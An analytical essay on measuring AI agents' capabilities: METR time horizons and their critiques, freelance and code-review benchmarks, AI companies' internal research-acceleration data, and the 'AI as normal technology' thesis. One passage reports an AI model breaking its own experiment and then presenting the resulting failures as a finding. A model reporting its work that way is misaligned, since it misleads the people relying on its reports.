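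Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Both findings can be true because designs could be getting steadily better even if none is good enough to use yet. But the gap matters for recursive self-improvement, because a large part of research is choosing what to measure or which direction to pursue, and the 27-hour figure covers only work that a program can score.

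### Reliability above 50%

Few employers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into other success rates. He suggested that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human time. Getting through two hours then means getting through one hour twice, so the probability of success is squared. The formula is the one for radioactive decay:

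p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent can do at a chosen success rate p, t = h × log₂(1/p). With a half-life of 27 hours, an agent can do tasks of up to 8.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%. It would complete a 40-hour task 36% of the time.

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio started close to that but has since fallen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

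| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 18 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | Just over 1 hour |

If the 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks of 2.7 to 5.4 hours with an 80% success rate, rather than tasks of 8.7 hours.

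Part of this gap comes from the logistic curve used to estimate the horizons. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) points out that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. To fit those failures, the curve has to slope more gently everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

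A critic has argued that METR's 80% horizons are far too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so the model gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes instead of 42. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because the results at each length include both easy and hard tasks. The critic accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the critic had treated guesses about human times as measurements. Because defensible methods give such different results, an 80% horizon is only a rough guide to the work an agent can do reliably.

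Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably "systematically decline as the task goes on", as Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If so, an agent that got through its first hour would be less likely to fail in its second. Ord reached this conclusion after Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that, as tasks get longer, success rates fall more slowly than a constant failure rate implies.

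Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose agents have a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Average success would be 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. Someone looking only at the averages would think nearly all the risk of failure came in the first hour, although the risk is constant throughout every task.

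Inferring what happens within a task also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models, using a task in which a program could check every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the instructions. The tasks were artificial, but the results are a direct reason not to use the curve to estimate an agent's risk of failure hour by hour.

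Repeated runs are more informative. If Ord's original model were right and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, requiring four successes out of four would divide the 50% horizon by four. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon fell only by a factor of about 2.4. Agents therefore tend to succeed again where they have succeeded before and fail again where they have failed, as GPT-5 did. This consistency is useful to someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week and can learn which jobs it handles, but it helps much less with a new job.

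METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a list of caveats for METR, one of the method's main developers estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 23 minutes calculated above is therefore an extrapolation that nobody has been able to check.

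### How robust the trend is

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. People differ in speed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

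If METR's task times are all wrong by the same proportion, the trend doesn't change. If every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, and the ratio between one year's horizon and the next would stay the same. The doubling time is wrong only if the percentage error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler identifies one way this could happen but lacks the data to test it. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would really have grown faster than the chart shows.

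Another weakness is that METR leaves out failed human attempts. If a tester gives up after five hours, that suggests the task takes longer than five hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting such attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's author defends leaving them out, saying that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's March analysis found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, so the time horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half. Leaving out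 the publicly available tasks instead lowered it to just over seven. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for AI equally well at all lengths. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to difficulty. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the increase from GPT-4's four minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour was less of an achievement than it looks on the chart. The criticism has little bearing on growth since then, because it has all been above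 30 minutes.

An older objection is that METR's method builds in the exponential trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. A reader replied in the comments that any sensible curve would put the 50% point in roughly the same place, midway between the task lengths at which a model nearly always succeeds and those at which it nearly always fails. The reader found the logarithmic scale for task length more questionable. Nguyen and Fithian make the stronger point that release dates play no part in the fit, so nothing in it forces horizons to rise steadily over time.

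Other analyses give similar rates of growth. The critic who disputed METR's 80% horizons got a doubling time of 4.3 months from METR's January data. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different set of machine-learning problems, though LLMs rather than people estimated how long those problems take a person. Forecasts built on the trend depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential, but the data do not yet show which, since several curves fit the past equally well.

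### How well the tasks stand in for real work

METR's testers were new to every task, while someone who has worked on a program for years knows where to look when it breaks. When METR compared the two groups on a small set of changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that took a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

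METR replies that its horizons should be read as describing the work of a new employee or a freelancer. On the same set of changes, agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when METR used the contractors' times. The criticism therefore affects how to interpret a horizon more than whether it is accurate. An employer replacing experienced staff should expect a much shorter horizon than one who would otherwise hire a freelancer.

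The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a definite standard of success, and none involves dealing with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is fairly good evidence that messiness shortens the time horizon but doesn't stop it from growing, although a program could score even METR's messier tasks.

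Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Developers train their models on checkable tasks in software and machine learning, the same kinds METR uses. Most of METR's tasks are private, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. This is better evidence against memorised answers than against practice on similar problems. METR's author concedes that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise. To avoid overstating real ability, METR would have to write more realistic exercises than the companies do, which is hard. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence that models are getting better at long tasks developers can train them for, but weaker evidence that they are getting better at other long tasks.

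Horizons can differ greatly in other fields. When METR applied the method elsewhere in 2025, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for programming, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. A model that could do an hour's programming could do only about a minute of this screen-based work. METR's author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. For some sets of tasks, length may not be the right measure. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it, and METR's author doesn't know why.

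METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it tried. If the rates are the same, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind, which is almost four years at seven months per doubling, or two years at 3.6 months. This assumes growth continues in that field, where developers may find it harder to generate practice tasks, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test with new measurements than as a forecast.

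Finally, METR found in follow-up work that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a program scored it. Software can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard to maintain. The automatic standard is fair in one respect, since the human times also come from attempts that only had to satisfy the scoring program. But a professional can usually do more thorough work when an employer asks for it, and an agent that passes the tests may not be able to. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal records from OpenAI and Google show far shorter 80% horizons on real work than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

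### When a long project is many short ones

Even with perfect measurements, the idea of a horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks, because human work seems to get easier to divide as it gets longer. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. A month-long software project divides quite well, and teams routinely plan such projects in pieces. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be a rare example of a single year-long task.

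If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a one-year project, with some of them acting as managers that divide up the work and keep records. Cotra points out that agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than any human team would tolerate. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team instead of one person. A project that hundreds of people could finish in a week would then count as a one-week task.

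Cotra doubts that dividing up the work will fully succeed. Projects benefit from people who understand the whole, and written plans never capture all of that understanding. She suggests that breaking a six-month project into pieces that people can complete without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task.

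## Results on real projects and inside AI companies

Freelance projects are a natural step up from timed exercises because clients already divide large jobs into self-contained pieces when they hire freelancers. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

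### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues about automating Epoch AI's work, the index contained 240 projects in 23 fields, and the best agent in the first results succeeded at six (2.5%). GPT-5 succeeded at four (1.7%), although it had scored 57% on the ten-part test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The work fell below a professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and was incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%.

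Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That would be about 99 successes on 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison.

A pass-or-fail score can jump even when the work improves gradually. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, an agent has the same independent chance q of meeting each one, and the project fails if the agent misses any of them. The success rate is then q²⁰. Raising q from 83.2% to 95.7% raises the success rate from about 2.5% to about 41%. A 90% success rate would require a q of about 99.5%. Real requirements differ in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows why a 2.5% success rate made agents look less capable than they were, and why the remaining failures may be slow to disappear.

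The rise is some of the best evidence that agents are also improving at work that software can't grade. It doesn't show whether they now succeed at some projects in every field or at nearly all the projects in a few. Freelance projects also come with a brief written for an outsider, so they don't test a large part of many jobs, such as working out what a colleague needs. A client who can't predict which projects will succeed still has to check every one.

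### Code and research that colleagues would accept

Most tests of programming agents check whether the finished code works when run. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched on October 27, 2026, instead tests whether a project's maintainers would merge the change, meaning add it to the shared code. Maintainers may reject a working change because it duplicates existing code or will be hard to modify later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%.

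This is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. With a score of 49.1%, someone has to review an agent's changes before using them. But maintainers also turn down many changes from people, so the score doesn't mean that agents are halfway to the standard of a human programmer.

Epoch AI used a similar standard to test models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

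One failure shows why the last third of the criteria can matter more than the rest. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report. But Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

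### OpenAI's records of delegated research

AI companies can observe everyday work on a scale that outside testers can't, because their own researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, draws on logs from its research organisation. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. The median researcher's daily agent use would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure activity, so they include time agents spend making no progress.

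OpenAI therefore also tried to measure success. It used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

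OpenAI used the same data to support its claim that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The need for intervention is compatible with that claim, which assumes human direction, but it means that overall success rates overstate what agents can do alone.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, published on November 18, estimates how often coding agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results in the first two rows below. The other two rows are rough horizons derived from those results.

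| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon that fits both rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon that fits both rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons come from METR's S-shaped curve, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds of success were 46/54, or 0.85, for the shorter tasks and 35/65, or 0.54, for the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. At that rate, the odds are 1 (a 50% chance) for tasks of 2 hours 13 minutes and 4 (an 80% chance) for tasks of 16 minutes.

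On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but this result is much less certain because it relies on extrapolating to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If it is right, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

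OpenAI changed its method for this comparison and warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate it if they have learned which tasks suit agents.

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A team that delegated more monitoring would therefore see its average success rate rise even if the agents stayed the same.

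### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

OpenAI's figures look very different from a 27-hour time horizon. Naam's November essay centres on this contrast and also uses data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He used the scores of each company's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate their METR horizon, then compared the estimate with the company's own records. At 80% success, the horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal records and 41 times the one from Google's.

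Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model as of September 1. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's two success rates imply a figure close to the first, 16 minutes.

He credits METR with trying to make its tasks more realistic and doesn't accuse it of bad faith. He argues that testers avoid the mess of real work because they need tasks a computer can mark. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence start from a horizon that is far too long and assume growth that the companies' records don't show.

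The larger ratios result largely from the conversion from ECI scores. The estimate of 26.7 hours is about as long as the best 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November. The 80% horizon corresponding to that measurement would be roughly 2.7 to 5.4 hours, or about 14 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. These ratios are still large, but far below 133.

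In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics. The first is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This is a fair objection to the exact ratios, but the gap also appears in METR's direct measurements. The second is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, might be far ahead. However, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by only three points on Epoch AI's software tests, or less than three months of progress at the recent pace. The third is that unreleased models could be further ahead, which nobody outside the companies can check.

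The third reply is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work, whereas benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.75% (the overall rates divided by 0.8), and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of almost three, but hardly a factor of 14.

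Differences in how well people know the code could explain more of the gap. METR bases its horizons on how long newcomers take, which in its own comparison was 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers took. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, a 12-minute task might take METR's testers 1 to 3.6 hours. That range overlaps with the 2.7 to 5.4 hours that METR's results suggest.

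Differences in scoring probably also widen the gap. A program scores METR's agents, while OpenAI's agents have to do what a colleague wanted, which may include things the colleague never wrote down. OpenAI's unassisted rate also excludes any task in which someone intervened. A researcher might intervene because the agent was stuck, or because she had changed her mind or didn't want to wait.

Context and impossible tasks together could account for the lower end of the gap, since 5 times 2.7 is about 14, but the size of each effect is a guess. To settle this, someone would have to time newcomers and experienced staff on a sample of a company's real tasks, then score agents on the same sample in both ways.

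Even if these replies explain the whole gap, the shorter horizon is still the relevant one for an employer replacing experienced staff. If context is the main cause, the gap is also evidence for Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn on the job, since an agent has to pick up the context again for every task, while an employee only has to learn it once.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and the table is consistent with this. But the 50% horizon in the table grew at close to METR's rate. So whether real work is falling behind the benchmarks depends on how much reliability the work requires.

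### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success at delegated tasks doesn't show whether AI research as a whole is speeding up. METR studied this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, which held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

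The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers its internal models. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

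METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warning that the scores may not reflect progress on broader, less defined work.

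METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. If the contributions simply add together and the pace doubled, AI would have added 80% of the old pace and other causes 20%. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

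Some staff estimates were far higher, reaching 12 times for October in informal polls on the company's Slack. METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People may be right that an agent saved them a week of work, but they can't easily observe how fast the whole company would have moved without it.

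Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

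METR says that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together, so the evidence doesn't necessarily show a larger effect. The public can treat METR's conclusion as the judgement of informed outsiders, giving it more weight than a company's claim about itself but less than a result that others can reproduce.

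The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private statements differed in tone. In August, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic wrote that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

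The public statement was literally consistent with these figures, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close to two they were. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

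### How close this is to recursive self-improvement

The assessment surprised some people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck to prevent it.

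A doubled pace doesn't establish that. Suppose each advance in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further advance r times as large. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. If r is ½, the laboratory makes twice as much progress as its people would have made alone and can stay at that pace indefinitely. If r reaches 1, the sum has no limit. METR's estimate is compatible both with r having settled near ½ and with r still rising, so repeated measurements would be more informative than a single estimate.

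The parts of research that AI can't yet speed up also limit how much faster research as a whole can go. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code once took half of all research time and really did become eight times faster, research as a whole would speed up by 1/(½ + ½ × ⅛), or about 1.8 times. Writing code a hundred times faster would raise that only to about 2.

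OpenAI expects the same effect, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck. That bottleneck may be high-level planning. OpenAI's September records show that use of agents had grown in every category of research work since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. At Anthropic, METR found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

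Computing power may also limit progress, because a laboratory can run only so many experiments at once, however quickly agents propose them. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to agents but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Google's weaker result could mean that it is behind Anthropic, that it uses a stricter standard, or that Anthropic's scores exaggerate real progress. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits a milder acceleration across the industry.

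A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by isolating the effect of the AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

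This is direct evidence that better AI can make AI researchers faster, which is the first step in the feedback loop. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, whose result was easy to measure. It compared two AI models, so the 1.8 isn't the gain over working without AI. It also doesn't show that the time saved would lead to a better model, since someone still has to decide which programs are worth speeding up.

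Todd's rough test for whether AI has taken over research is to compare losing the AI with losing the researchers. OpenAI asked its staff a milder version of that question. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence, but these suggest that agents already matter a great deal, though less than a team's people. They also suggest that a given percentage cut in computing power would hurt more than the same cut in staff. If so, adding more AI researchers would eventually do little without more computers for their experiments.

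## The case that AI is a normal technology

Better AI doesn't by itself remove bottlenecks such as a shortage of computers for experiments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the economy is full of such bottlenecks, and that AI will therefore transform it over decades rather than years. They argued this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

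### What the thesis does and does not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that transformative economic and social effects will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in control. They recommend treating AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this view as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

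Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but rejects the policy advice, because he thinks AI's risks are abnormal enough to justify restrictions on what companies may release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their forecast and their policy advice rest on different arguments. Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm, so for misuse they rely on making society more resilient. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell adds that they oppose only aggressive safety laws written for a future superintelligence, which they expect to miss their target, and not laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

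Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal", which in the essay covers even electricity and the internet. Narayanan compares the scale of AI's effects to the industrial revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they expect these effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Exam scores and time horizons therefore can't directly settle whether AI is a normal technology.

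Narayanan agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks that even if model development stopped today, existing models would transform the economy over a couple of decades as people removed the barriers to using them. But he doubts that humanlike AI is close.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

The framework adapts a theory that the sociologist Everett Rogers popularized in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers described adoption as an S-shaped curve. A few people try something new, many others copy them, and growth slows once few non-users remain. In the simplest version, a fraction N of people use the technology, and new users join at a rate of rN(1 − N) a year. If r is 0.5, use takes about nine years to rise from 1% to 50%, and another nine to reach 99%. If r is 1, both periods halve. The curve doesn't measure how much users have changed their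 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore divide the process into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, with software engineering as the example.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Speed limit | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and better models | LLMs | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
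| Innovation | Companies turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Products need reliability, and the last details take a lot of work | Studies of people working with and without the product |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Users have to learn, and risky uses need a safety record | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Firms and institutions reorganise | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly | Economic indicators |

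The limit on invention looks like the weakest of the four. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and that the transformer had dominated for most of the last decade. But capabilities have advanced quickly, and METR's time horizons now double every few months. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most of the argument concerns the later stages.

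At the innovation stage they emphasise the gap between capability and reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan described testing models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He explained that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can automate those, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so a person has to check everything. The slow gain in reliability fits OpenAI's internal records, where the estimated 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled. But METR's repeated runs suggest that agents at least partly succeed at the same tasks each time, which makes them more useful.

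Adoption is slower than the number of people with access suggests. ChatGPT gave hundreds of millions of people access to reasoning models almost at once, yet Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year later fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Firms also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI product may have to learn separately in each industry or even each company.

Narayanan illustrates the last and slowest stage with factories. As in the textile mills, owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with electric power. The larger gains came from laying out the factory around an assembly line, with power wherever a machine needed it. He says this took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws. In his view, companies that hope to swap an employee for an AI agent are repeating the owners' first mistake. He thinks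 the equivalent reorganisation has barely begun even in software engineering, where people adopted agents early.

The electrification of factories is a weak basis for forecasting how long AI adoption will take, since it doesn't show that reorganising an accounting firm around AI would also take 40 years.

### "Unless and until" a discontinuity

In the July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. This was more cautious than the 2025 guide, in which he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They did admit in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case.

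Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies the others, while many people in AI assume that the first would lead almost automatically to the rest. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tested thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked, as older software already does. Replacing the creativity of the world's hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would be a far greater achievement. Because models are best at tasks whose results can be checked, he expects self-improvement to make them faster and cheaper before it makes them more creative.

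Narayanan's other reason is that many limits lie outside the AI. A new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people, and no amount of computing can replace them. Predicting the weather precisely a year ahead is practically impossible for any intelligence, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. He thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction, and that people already perform them nearly as well as is possible.

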